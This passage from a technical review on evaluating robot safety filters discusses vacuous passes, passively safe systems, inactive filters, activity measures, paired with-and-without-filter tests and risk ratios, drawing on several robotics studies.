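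Hao compared two rewards. One penalises the arm only while it is inside a pillar. The other adds a potential field, a penalty that begins 8 cm from the pillar's surface and grows as the arm gets closer. Hao trained a policy with each reward on pillars of 3 cm radius, then tested both policies on thicker ones.

| Pillar radius | Collision, contact penalty only | Safe success, contact penalty only | Collision, with potential field | Safe success, with potential field |
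|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm | 6.5% | 92.5% | 0% | 94.3% |
| 3.5 cm | 30.1% | 69.3% | 0% | 94.3% |
| 4.0 cm | 66.7% | 32.9% | 0% | 94.3% |
| 5.0 cm | about 82% | 17.2% | 0.9% | 93.5% |
| 5.5 cm | 90.4% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 89.4% |

The policy with only the contact penalty reaches its goal in about 99% of runs at every pillar radius. It gets no information about the pillars, so it takes the same path however thick they are, and at a radius of 5 cm that path goes through a pillar in roughly four runs out of five. The policy with the potential field reaches its goal in about 94% of runs, so ranking the policies by success rate would put the more dangerous one first.

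The safe success rate does not have this problem, because a run with a collision can't count as a safe success whether or not it continues. Ending these same runs at first contact would leave the safe success rates unchanged, but the ordinary success rate at 5.5 cm would fall from about 99% to 9.5%.

The pillars also affected what the policies learned, because passing through one carried only a small penalty during training. Hao notes that this accounts for part of the steep decline. Making the penalty 50 times larger raised safe success at 5.5 cm only to 18.0%. Ending runs at contact did not solve the problem either, because in early trials the policy without the potential field then collided in every run.

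### Which numbers to report

A joint outcome table gives the share of runs with each combination of task and safety results. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) uses four classes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Such a table would have immediately shown that the arm passed through the pillars. The "safe failure" class mixes very different runs, though. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends splitting it into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions. Tests of safety filters should also list exits and timeouts separately, because a shift from collisions to harmless exits means something different from a shift to stalls.

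Even a detailed table of outcomes doesn't show when runs ended. If both hazards in the worked example were ten times as high, at 0.02 and 0.1, the table would still show 17% collisions and 83% exits, but the average run would last 8 steps instead of 83. Reporting when each run ended would show the difference.

Safe success is harder to inflate, because exits and stalls lower it just as collisions do. For the same reason, it can't be used to tell a filter that stalls from one that crashes, as with UNISafe and SafeOnly in the block-pulling test.

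A rate per step, per hour or per kilometre, like the collisions per km in the comparison of eleven driving filters, corrects for short runs. In the worked example, this rate is the same with and without exits. But the choice of unit matters when a robot stands still. If the exits in the example are stalls that last until the step limit, the rate falls from 2 to about 0.4 collisions per 1,000 steps, because the stationary steps count as exposure. A rate per kilometre would not fall, since a stalled robot covers no distance. In a crowd, however, the rate per kilometre can rise while the robot stands still, because people can walk into it.

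Both kinds of rate also assume that every stretch of exposure is equally dangerous. A robot that circles in an empty corner adds distance without risking a collision. Counting violations per opportunity, as *SafeManip* does, avoids this problem, but testers must then define an opportunity. Whatever the unit, they should divide total collisions by total exposure instead of averaging the rates of individual runs. A run that crashes after 10 m has a rate of 100 collisions per km and would dominate the average.

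Testers can let a run continue after a non-fatal event to see what an early ending would have cut off. In simulation, they can record the time and type of the first event before continuing, which gives them results both with and without early stopping. Later events are less reliable, though. A real robot arm that hit a pillar would stop or break, and a car that has just bounced off a kerb may be more likely to hit something else, so later collisions are not independent evidence about the filter.

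## How can a filter that does nothing score zero collisions?

The filter claim is that if the policy proposes an action that would lead to an avoidable failure, the filter prevents that failure. A *demand* is an occasion when the policy, left alone, would cause a failure that the filter can still prevent. In a test without demands, every filter satisfies the claim, even one that is switched off. Logicians call such a claim vacuously true. For example, "Every passenger who used the emergency exit got out unharmed" is vacuously true of a flight on which nobody used the exit, even if the exit was jammed. A *vacuous pass* is a test that a filter passes because no demand arose.

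### Vacuity checks in formal verification

Engineers who verify computer chips have long had the same problem. They use model checkers, programs that prove a design meets a written specification for all possible inputs. A typical specification requires the chip to grant every request eventually. A chip that never receives a request meets this specification even if its granting circuit is broken. Engineers call this *antecedent failure* and trace the idea to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994).

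A failed check is easier to interpret than a passed one. According to *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, a model checker that finds a violation also supplies an example of it, but most tools supply no such evidence for a pass. Similarly, when a robot collides with something in a test, the log shows what went wrong, but the log of a run without collisions may contain nothing about the filter.

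The standard remedy is to make the specification harder and check it again. For the chip, the harder version replaces "the chip grants the request" with something impossible:

- original: whenever a request occurs, a grant follows
- harder: whenever a request occurs, something impossible follows

The harder version can hold only if no request ever occurs, so if the chip passes both versions, the first pass was vacuous. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies this check to recorded signals from physical systems. For a safety filter, the harder version is "no demand ever arises", and logs that satisfy it do not test the claim about the filter.

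A pass can be vacuous because of the tests or because of the system itself. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* calls a pass *weakly vacuous* if part of the specification made no difference in the tests engineers ran, and *strongly vacuous* if that part makes no difference for any input. A weakly vacuous pass means either that there were too few tests or that the system can never produce the situation that part covers. For a filter, the first case is a policy that would place demands on the filter in other scenes, and the second is a policy that never needs it.

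Verification engineers disagree about how much a vacuous pass matters. Ball and Kupferman quote an early industrial report in which about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In that team's experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem.

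*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) examines computer security systems in which a learned model decides who may open which file, and a small trusted program, much like a safety filter, refuses any request on a fixed list of prohibitions. Three language models each read plain-English descriptions of five access policies and wrote prohibitions for the list, 113 in all. Each prohibition then went through a soundness check, which it passed if it blocked no request that the real policy grants.

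Twelve of the 113 prohibitions covered no request, so they passed automatically. For example, all three models turned a sentence restricting what "Registered Private Receivers" could do into a prohibition, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. If someone registered one of them, the prohibition would start to apply without having been tested on a real request.

Mismatched vocabulary can have the same effect. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati deliberately wrote six prohibitions using informal names from the descriptions, such as "stock refill notifications", instead of the system's labels. All six covered no requests and passed the soundness check. A robot's filter would be just as empty if it looked for objects labelled "person" while the camera software labelled them "pedestrian". Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore also require each prohibition to cover at least one request,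 which the same pass through the data can check.

### Why no demand arises

The most obvious reason is that the policy is already safe, or at least safe enough to get through a small test without a collision. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* notes that demonstrations typically use between 10 and 100 trials. If a policy crashes in 1% of runs on its own, a test with the filter switched off has a 90% chance of zero collisions in 10 runs (0.99¹⁰) and a 37% chance in 100.

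Demands are also rare if the policy is too cautious to approach a hazard, or if the scene contains few hazards. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* has figures on both, because it tested policies with the filter off. Simulated robots had to cross a 10 m by 10 m arena with round obstacles. The figures below are for CBF-RL, an existing method that keeps a filter on during training and penalises the policy for approaching obstacles, so that the policy can later run without the filter. Each cell gives the share of episodes with a collision, then the share of robots that reached their goal.

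| Scene, no filter | Robots that obey velocity commands | Robots that obey acceleration commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0.0%, 99.3% | 2.7%, 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 5.7%, 37.7% | 22.7%, 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 4.7%, 0.0% | 44.0%, 11.4% |

(Each cell covers 300 episodes, with policies trained for that setting. The robots sense only what is nearby.)

In the top left cell, a filter that does nothing would have scored zero collisions in 300 episodes, with nearly every robot reaching its goal, because the scene with one robot was too easy. In the bottom left cell, it would have looked about 95% safe because the robots never got anywhere. Their training had penalised them for approaching any obstacle or other robot, and every route through a crowded crossing requires that. Testers can easily spot such overly cautious behaviour if they also report how many robots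 reached their goals.

The layout of a scene can affect the collision rate as much as the number of hazards does. The paper also reports tests of its own policies without a filter, with 16 robots and two obstacles. The robots collided in 7.0% of episodes when they all had to cross the centre of the arena, but in less than 1% when the starts and goals were random.

A distant start can prevent demands if the time limit is short. Suppose the cart with the defective policy starts 60 m from the wall and each run is limited to 40 steps, or 4 seconds. The cart drives 40 m and is still 20 m from the wall when the run times out, so no filter would have needed to act. With a limit of 70 steps, the unfiltered cart would have hit the wall at 10 m/s.

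### Robots that are safe when they do nothing

Some robots are so easy to keep safe that even a crude filter succeeds. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Taekyung Kim calls them *passively safe*. The definition starts from the usual way of writing a system's motion:

rate of change of the state = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state and u is the command. The drift, f(x), describes how the state changes when the command is zero. A system is passively safe with respect to a set of states if the drift alone never takes it out of that set. A zero command is then always a safe fallback, provided the system can execute it.

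The simplest example is a *single integrator*, a robot whose velocity equals its command. Its equation is dp/dt = u, where p is the position and u is the command, so the drift is zero. A zero command stops the robot at once and keeps it in place. In a static room, the robot can stop a millimetre from a wall, however fast it was moving.

In a *double integrator*, the command sets the acceleration. The state then includes both the position p and the velocity v:

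dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u

The drift is now (v, 0), so a robot with a zero command keeps moving at its current velocity. The cart, a double integrator, rolls into the wall if it gets a zero command at 10 m/s.

If both robots use a naive filter that only checks whether the next step would end inside an obstacle, the single integrator avoids collisions because the filter can always command zero velocity. The cart first fails the check about 1 m from the wall, but it needs 10 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s.

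Kim tested this difference in simulation, with ten round obstacles in a 10 m by 10 m workspace and 100 random trials for each setting. One filter used a barrier condition, and the other used a naive check of the next one or two time steps.

| Robot | Filter | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | Barrier condition, five settings | 0% |
| Single integrator | Naive check | 0% |
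| Arm with three joints, velocity commands | Barrier condition, five settings | 0% |
| Arm with three joints, velocity commands | Naive check | 0% |
| Double integrator | Barrier condition, cautious settings | 0% |
| Double integrator | Barrier condition, most aggressive setting | 50–82% |
| Double integrator | Naive check | 87–93% |

(The ranges cover top speeds from 1 to 5 m/s.)

The naive check fails even at 1 m/s. With a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², the robot needs 10 cm to stop, but the check covers only the next 0.02 seconds, in which the robot travels 2 cm.

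These zeros are not vacuous passes in the strict sense, because a single integrator with its filter switched off would still drive into an obstacle if the policy told it to, so a filter can be needed. But a sound filter and a naive one get the same score, so the test can't show that the sound one is any better. Kim criticises papers that state a theorem for general systems, including those with inertia, and then test it on a single integrator or a velocity-controlled arm.

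Modelling an arm this way can be reasonable, because many arms have a fast inner controller that tracks velocity commands closely, and at low speed the stopping distance may be smaller than the filter's margin. The model becomes misleading when the arm moves fast or carries a heavy load, and a test in the same idealised simulation would not reveal the error.

Passive safety also depends on a static scene. If an obstacle moves toward the robot, the safety margin shrinks even when the robot does nothing, as it did for the stopped robot in Malmir and colleagues' crowd. Kim treats this shrinkage as a "virtual drift" that the robot cannot control. Although the robot in Kim's crowd simulation is a single integrator, it still had collisions when the filter was on.

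### Filters that are inactive when needed

A vacuous pass is most harmful when it hides a filter that cannot act. One way to build such a filter by accident is to choose a barrier function whose rate of change does not depend on the command. Suppose the cart's developers use the plain distance d as the barrier function h, instead of the spare distance d − v²/(2a). Then dh/dt = −v, and with α(h) = h the barrier condition becomes

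v ≤ d

with v in metres per second and d in metres. The acceleration, which is the only thing the filter controls, has disappeared from the condition. At 10 m/s and more than 10 m from the wall, every acceleration satisfies the condition, so the filter passes the nominal action. Closer than 10 m, no acceleration satisfies it. If the filter then falls back on the nominal action, as Rahmadiansah's does within the drone's acceleration limit, it never changes a single action and the cart hits the wall at 10 m/s.

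The same broken filter looks perfect with the competent policy, which starts braking 12.5 m from the wall and stops 2.5 m short of it. During braking, v² = 10d − 25. The condition v ≤ d therefore requires d² − 10d + 25 ≥ 0, or (d − 5)² ≥ 0, which is always true. The solver finds a solution at every step, the filter changes nothing, and the cart stops on its marker. The correct switching filter also left this drive unchanged, so the test does not distinguish the two filters.

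The command can also drop out of the condition at only some states, which is harder to notice. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, simulated a simple system fitted to data from a real drone. Its state has two parts, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is the rate at which x₁ changes. The safe set is an ellipse, h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂². Working out the derivative from their equations gives

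dh/dt = −x₂(1.90x₁ + 0.80x₂ + 144.72u)

When x₂ = 0, the right side is zero whatever u is. Any command then satisfies the barrier condition inside the safe set, so the filter passes whatever the policy proposes. This would last only an instant if the filter acted continuously, but a real filter acts at intervals, so the system keeps applying the unchecked command until the next step. In the simulation, the filter acted every 0.001 seconds, yet its commands began to jump between −3.20 and 2.04 and the system left the safe set, as it did with no filter. When Brunke and colleagues made the filter switch to a known safe controller near x₂ = 0, the commands stopped jumping and the system stayed in the safe set.

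Other filters are inactive because they pass the nominal action through when they find no safe one. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) compares its own filter with two simpler ones on a simulated car in a square corridor. The policy only drove straight ahead at 3.5 m/s, so the filter had to do all the steering. One of the simpler filters uses several neural networks that each predict the effect of an action. At every step it considers 200 random actions and keeps those on which the predictions nearly agree. It then executes the one closest to the nominal action, or the nominal action itself if none qualifies.

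| Filter | Time in collision with a wall | Total size of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 0 |
| Network agreement, strict threshold | 78.7% | 28.7 |
| Network agreement, medium threshold | 78.6% | 42.8 |
| Network agreement, loose threshold | 81.5% | 208.9 |
| Castañeda and colleagues' filter | 1.6% | 278.1 |

The stricter threshold unexpectedly led to less correction than the loose one. This is probably because often none of the 200 actions met the strict threshold, so the nominal action went through unchanged. The paper does not report how often this happened. Pass-through cannot fully explain why the filter did not help, because the large corrections under the loose threshold did not help either.

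A correct filter can also be inactive, for example because it has the wrong estimate of the robot's position. In all these cases, the fault becomes visible only when a situation requires the filter to intervene.

### When the policy needs no filter

Developers can reasonably reply that they care about the robot, not the filter. If a delivery robot completes thousands of realistic runs without a collision, that is good evidence for the claim about the system as a whole, whether or not the filter ever acted. A filter that rarely has to act may also be a sign that the rest of the robot is well engineered.

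Some researchers aim for a policy that needs no filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trains teams of robots with a central filter and then removes it, partly to reduce the computation and information required. For 20 robots, the filter needs every robot's position and proposed action and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. The learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and uses only what that robot can sense.

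Simply switching the filter off after training fails badly. During training, the filter turns an unsafe proposal into a safe action, so the result is good and the policy learns that the proposal was fine. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy never learns how to get out of one.

The method deals with these problems separately. First, the policy learns from the actions that the filter let the robots execute, instead of from its own proposals. Second, the training software generates states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's action in each one, and trains the policy to copy that action. This second step is called *distillation*. The robots never have to enter those states, so training stays free of collisions.

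The researchers tested each part of the method by leaving it out. All the policies below ran without a filter, on robots controlled by acceleration commands. The researchers trained the policies with three robots and four obstacles, then also tested them with 16 robots and two obstacles, without further training.

| What the policy learned from | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
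|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions and distillation (full method) | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Its own proposals and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Its own proposals only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

With the filter on, none of these training runs recorded a collision. A developer who looked only at the training logs would have seen zero collisions for both the first policy and the last. Without the filter, the first policy still had no collisions, but the last collided in nearly every episode.

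The full method had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered episodes across six settings, which covered one or three robots and both kinds of command. The researchers also flew the policies on small real drones, three or five at a time. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

The success depended on how the robots sensed their surroundings. The 1,800 episodes used policies that sense only nearby objects. Policies with a view of the whole scene collided in 7–8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles. In scenes with eight obstacles, one such policy collided in 98% of episodes, even though it had trained in such scenes.

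### When the policy, scene or robot changes

Zero collisions in a test is evidence about the whole system, but only with the policy, scenes and robot tested. If one of them changes, the filter may need to intervene for the first time, and a test in which it never needed to intervene gives no reason to expect it to succeed.

Policies change most often, because developers retrain them. Since the filter's design does not depend on the task, a team will expect it to work with retrained policies. But if every earlier policy was safe on its own, the team has never seen the filter prevent anything. The last policy in the table above shows how much can depend on the filter.

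Changing the scene reveals smaller weaknesses. In the distillation experiments, the fully trained policies had no collisions in scenes with up to eight robots. With 20 robots in random positions, they collided in 3.3% of episodes, and in the harder layout, where all robots cross the centre, collisions began with more than 12 robots. The paper proves a bound on the method's collision probability for robots that obey velocity commands, but the bound assumes that the invented training states cover the states the robots will meet, and three robots rarely produce the crowding that 16 do.

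Bringing the filter back for larger teams would be an obvious precaution. There is evidence that it would help here, because the same filter kept the worst policies in the table from colliding throughout their training. A vacuous pass would not have given the developers this evidence.

Changing the robot can make an easy problem hard, as it did for the naive check in Kim's simulations. The distillation method's theory also depends on the type of robot. For robots that obey velocity commands, the paper proves that its training filter always has a solution, because standing still satisfies every constraint, and that training never causes a collision. For robots that obey acceleration commands, in some states no action satisfies the constraints, and the paper gives no such guarantee.

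## How can we tell whether the filter was needed and whether it helped?

The most direct way to tell is to repeat the same runs with the filter switched off and compare how they end. If every run is safe both times, the filter was not needed in those runs and the test was a vacuous pass. Many papers instead report how often or how strongly the filter acted, which takes less work to measure. These activity measures help developers find faults, but a filter can act often without preventing any accidents, or prevent dozens while changing only a few per cent of actions.

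### Measures of activity

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Share of steps at which the filter changed the action | How large the changes were, and whether they fell in one run or many |
| Correction size | Average difference between proposed and executed actions | Whether the filter made one emergency stop or many small adjustments |
| Runs with an intervention | Share of runs with at least one change | Whether the run was in danger |
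| Fallback rate | Share of steps at which the filter used its fallback | Why it did so |
| Infeasible steps | Steps at which no action satisfied the constraints | Whether the fallback still avoided the failure |
| Activation while watching | Changes the filter would have made while the policy's own actions go through | Whether those changes would have worked |

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, recorded several of these for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. In their simulation, the vehicle ahead either brakes hard or stops and starts, and the car's weight, its response to commands and the slope of the road vary. They tested each filter on the same 2,400 runs, driven by twelve controllers.

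The researchers kept two safety results apart. A collision is a gap of 0.5 m or less. A run counts as safe only if it has no collision and the gap never falls below 3 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. The table shows three of their eight filters:

| Filter | Collisions | Safe runs | Steps changed | Average correction | Fallback steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 904 | 1,001 | – | – | – |
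| Projecting filter, one model of the car | 0 | 1,785 | 8.11% | 0.0177 | 0.60% |
| Adaptive RACF, extra margin based on recent prediction errors | 0 | 2,262 | 6.63% | 0.0183 | 0.95% |
| Projecting filter, eight models of the car | 0 | 2,375 | 8.02% | 0.0179 | 0.73% |

(Commands range from −1 to 1, so a correction of 0.0177 is small on average.)

All eight filters had zero collisions, so they would tie in a table of how runs ended. The activity measures don't distinguish them well either. The two projecting filters changed almost the same share of steps by almost the same average amount, yet the one with eight models kept a safe gap in 590 more runs. The difference must come from when each filter acted and what it did then, which the averages don't show.

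Interventions that are rare per step can also occur in most runs. In a smaller experiment with 180 runs, a version of RACF fell back on full braking at only 1.4% of steps, but those steps occurred in 140 of the runs. Zhou and colleagues then checked whether any command could have satisfied all the filter's constraints at each fallback step. Harder braking never makes any of these constraints harder to satisfy, so if full braking violates one, no other command can satisfy them all. Of the 1,224 fallback steps, 812 had no solution. At the other 412, a solution existed but the solver failed to find it. The gap was too short at 439 of the steps without a solution and at none of the solver failures. A single fallback rate would combine solver failures with steps where no command could satisfy the constraints.

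### A filter that only watches

Testers can also compute a filter's corrections without applying them. Xu and Alrifaee (2026) did this in *Beyond Safety Filtering* with policies that steer simulated vehicles through a four-way intersection. At every step they calculated the filter's correction, then executed the policy's own action. Their "activation degree" is based on the size of the corrections, not on the share of steps at which the filter would have intervened.

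They compared three ways of rewarding safety during training, using the best policy from each. The policy trained with penalties for breaking the filter's barrier conditions had an activation degree of 1.3%, compared with 1.9% for one rewarded for a long time to collision and 10.0% for one rewarded for keeping its distance. The 1.3% partly reflects the training, because that policy practised on the same kind of conditions that the filter checks. A low activation degree shows agreement with the filter, which doesn't necessarily mean safe driving. However, a separate score, which counts completed crossings minus collisions with a small penalty for discomfort, ranked the policies in the same order, at 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5.

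A filter that only watches never applies its corrections, so the test also can't show whether they would have worked or what the filter would have faced next. The choice of correction can greatly change how often a filter intervenes. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, two filters with the same trigger and margin intervened on 20.6% of steps when the response was to hold still and 2.0% when it was to retreat. An arm that holds still stays where the trigger fires while the policy keeps commanding it forward, so the filter keeps intervening.

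### The filter-inactive set

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares filters by their *filter-inactive set*, the set of states in which a filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. For the cart with the defective policy at 10 m/s, the switching filter leaves the action unchanged when the cart is at least 11 m from the wall, while the projecting filter does so only from 20 m. If both filters keep the system safe and the policy is worth following, the filter with the larger set is better.

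A proof can sometimes rank two filters this way without a test. Model predictive shielding accepts the policy's action if the fallback would still work one step later. The gatekeeper filter also tries later switching times, up to some horizon, and accepts the action if any of them works. Gatekeeper therefore accepts every action that shielding accepts, and perhaps more.

How often a filter acts depends on which states the runs visit. In the hallway where an obstacle keeps sweeping through, only gatekeeper got the robot to its goal. It kept the policy's action at 87.5% of steps, while shielding kept it at 55.3% and Backup CBF, a projecting filter, at 28.8%.

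### Acting when nothing was wrong

The same review includes a highway test in which the car's own lane is clear. Another vehicle is moving in the next lane, and the fallback is a change to an empty lane beyond it. Gatekeeper never intervened, so its runs show that the policy alone drives straight on to its goal. Shielding and Backup CBF nevertheless moved the car over, overriding the policy 32.5% and 39.2% of the time. They tested safety by checking whether the lane change would work, although the car had no need to change lanes.

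In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) counted such cases at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. They ran 100 test cases for each number of vehicles, with and without their filter.

| Vehicles | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with an intervention | Cases with a collision, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
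| 4 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 0 |

The filter must have acted in every case that it saved, so of the 38 cases in which it acted with five vehicles, 15 needed it and 23 did not. Counting all 38 as prevented crashes would overstate the filter's benefit by a factor of about two and a half.

An intervention can be justified even if it turns out to be unnecessary, because the filter has to decide before it knows what the policy will do next, and a run that ends safely may have come very close to a crash. Park, Sung and Ahn therefore limit a different kind of unnecessary intervention. Their filter samples plans that could follow the proposed action, and overrides the action only if none of them is safe. If it overrides after sampling 757 plans, then almost certainly at most 10% of all plans drawn this way would have been safe.

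That guarantee depends on how the filter draws its plans. In a test with one robot among obstacles, a filter that searched several routes at once intervened at 4,672 grid positions, while one that concentrated on a single route intervened at 5,730. Both satisfied the 10% limit.

A filter that intervenes more often does not necessarily protect better, as COMBO's results in the block-pulling test showed. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained filters to keep two-armed robots from hitting a box in their path. Without a filter, the robots hit it in 64.1% of runs. The paper compared the full filter with three versions that lacked one or two components, on the same scenes. On the robots used in training, the version that intervened most often (20.2% of steps) had the highest collision rate of the four (45.4%), and the version that intervened least often (7.7%) had the lowest (37.1%).

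### The same run with and without the filter

In a paired test, testers run every start state twice with the same random seed, once with the filter and once without. The seed is the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, so both runs should get the same sensor noise and the same pedestrians. Suppose a test of 200 pairs gives these results:

| | Safe with the filter | Unsafe with the filter |
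|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe without the filter** | Fixed: 52 | Unsafe in both: 8 |
| **Safe without the filter** | Safe in both: 136 | Broken: 4 |

The filter was needed in the 60 runs that were unsafe without it, provided they started from recoverable states. It helped in 52 of those runs, but it also made four otherwise safe runs unsafe.

If the testers published only the two rates, readers would see unsafe runs fall from 30% to 6%. A filter that made 48 unsafe runs safe and no safe runs unsafe would produce the same rates, with 12 runs unsafe with or without it. Its developers should look for hazards that it misses. The developers of the filter in the table also have to find out how it caused four accidents.

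To check that such a result isn't luck, researchers often use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that ended the same way. If the filter had no real effect, each of the 56 changed pairs would be as likely to be broken as fixed, and a split at least as uneven as 52 to 4 would occur about once in 90 billion tests.

Readers can sometimes work out a minimum number of broken runs from published rates. Tabbara and colleagues give collision rates but no fixed and broken counts. They tested one filter on Piper, a robot it had never trained on, and the collision rate rose from 51.6% without the filter to 56.0% with it, over five tasks with 50 runs each. On three of the tasks, collisions rose by seven, three and two runs. The scenes were identical, so the filter must have broken at least 12 runs, though it may have broken many more and fixed others.

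### The risk ratio

Aviation engineers judge collision avoidance systems for aircraft by a similar comparison. They usually define the *risk ratio* as the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system, divided by the probability without it, over the same encounters. For the 200 pairs, with unsafe runs in place of near collisions, this gives

risk ratio = unsafe runs with the filter / unsafe runs without it = 12/60 = 0.20

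The ratio is the sum of an *unresolved* part, 8/60 = 0.13, from runs that the filter failed to make safe, and an *induced* part, 4/60 = 0.07, from runs that it made unsafe. A ratio of 0 means no unsafe runs remain, and a ratio above 1 means the filter does more harm than good. A vacuous pass has no risk ratio because no runs were unsafe without the filter.

The risk ratio depends on the policy as well as the filter. Suppose a better policy is unsafe in only 6 of 200 runs, and the filter makes the same proportion of unsafe runs safe, and of safe runs unsafe, as before. On average, about 0.8 of the 6 unsafe runs stay unsafe, and about 5.5 of the 194 safe runs become unsafe. The risk ratio is (0.8 + 5.5)/6, or about 1.06, so a filter that prevented four fifths of the accidents with the old policy now causes slightly more accidents than it prevents.

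The risk ratio also depends on what counts as unsafe. In the cruise-control study, every filter has a risk ratio of 0 for collisions. Under the stricter definition of unsafe, 1,399 runs were unsafe without a filter. Adaptive RACF made 1,261 of them safe and made no safe run unsafe, so its risk ratio of 0.10 comes entirely from the 138 runs that stayed unsafe.

### Fixed and broken runs on a robot arm

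*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) reports paired tests of a filter for simulated robot arms. The policies are vision-language-action models that propose half a second of movement at a time. The arm carries out the first half of each proposal before the policy is queried for a new one, and each query is called a *decision*. A run is unsafe if the arm moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm, presses with more than 200 N, hits itself, or tilts a carried object too far.

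At each decision, the filter saves the simulator's exact state, simulates the policy's proposal, and restores the state. If it finds a violation, it tries 15 other proposals from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short lifting motions.

With the policy π0.5, the filter departed from the original proposal at 3.6% of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial, a standard set of tasks, and at 4.9% on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks. Even so, on LIBERO-Spatial it fixed 46 of 400 runs and broke none. The table gives results whose risk ratios can be calculated from the published rates and counts. LIBERO-Plus adds disturbances to the tasks, and π0-FAST is another policy.

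| Policy and tasks | Pairs | Unsafe without the filter | Fixed | Broken | Risk ratio | Unresolved part | Induced part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 200 | 59 | 50 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus version | 210 | 72 | 55 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| π0-FAST, tasks it usually does safely | 500 | 81 | 64 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| π0-FAST, tasks it usually does unsafely | 500 | 298 | 122 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

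The filter rarely did harm, but most of the remaining risk is unresolved, partly because the policy often produces no safe proposal. In 43–44% of the decisions where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, all 64 proposals that Bolla sampled were unsafe too.

There was a price in task success. On LIBERO-10 it fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, although safe success rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

The intervention log would be a poor guide to which part of this filter improved safety. Bolla removed each part in turn. Without the lifting motions, the safety rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. With the lifting motions but no choice among the policy's other proposals, it was only 0.8 points lower, which could be chance. Yet the filter had switched to another proposal at least once in 41 of the 46 fixed runs on LIBERO-Spatial.

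The experiments also include a filter that sometimes fails to raise an alarm because its position estimates are wrong. It gets object positions from a neural network that reads camera images, and the network's errors on the objects the task involves are sometimes large. The filter raises an alarm only for new violations, so it raised none at the 25% of decisions where these errors made it look as if a limit had already been broken. An intervention rate would count those decisions as ones where the policy needed no help. The problem was visible in the paired runs, where this version kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than one with random position errors of about the same median size.

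### The smallest correction is not the safest

The battery-recycling study used paired seeds to test whether a small correction is a sign of quality. In its task, an arm must not bring a conductive object close to both terminals of a battery at once, and a run is hazardous if the object comes within 20 mm of both. Only the response differs in the comparison below, with the trigger and margin held fixed.

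| Response | Hazardous runs | Task success | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 26.9% | 44.8% | – |
| Hold still | 3.6% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 1.6% | 42.7% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction found by projection | 14.1% | 46.9% | 1.7% |
| First safe option close to the command | 21.9% | 50.0% | 3.5% |

Projection and retreat intervened about equally often, but projection, which keeps the object at the edge of the danger zone, had almost nine times as many hazardous runs. Its task success was slightly higher than retreat's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

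This result applies to hazards that depend on distance, in a simulation where the projection was approximate and had no guarantee. A projecting filter with a sound certified set can safely let the system move along the edge of that set, but if the filter's margins are slightly wrong, the system is most at risk there.

With a second policy in the same study, the two responses that stay close to the command intervened at 0.7% and 0.8% of steps and left the hazard and task success rates exactly as they were without a filter. A monitor that reacts to contact intervened on 9.7% of actions and also left the hazard rate unchanged, because two thirds of the hazardous events involve no contact. Seventeen runs that succeeded without this monitor failed with it, and only two changed from failure to success.

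### Where pairing breaks down

Pairing assumes that two runs with the same seed would be identical if the filter did nothing. Testers can check this by switching the filter on but ignoring its output. When Bolla did this with 200 pairs, the safety result differed in one. Where the logs diverged, the first difference was in a rendered camera image. On another benchmark, RoboCasa, only 107 of 150 pairs matched at the first decision, and Bolla analysed only those. One or two of the four broken runs in the worked example might therefore be due to such noise.

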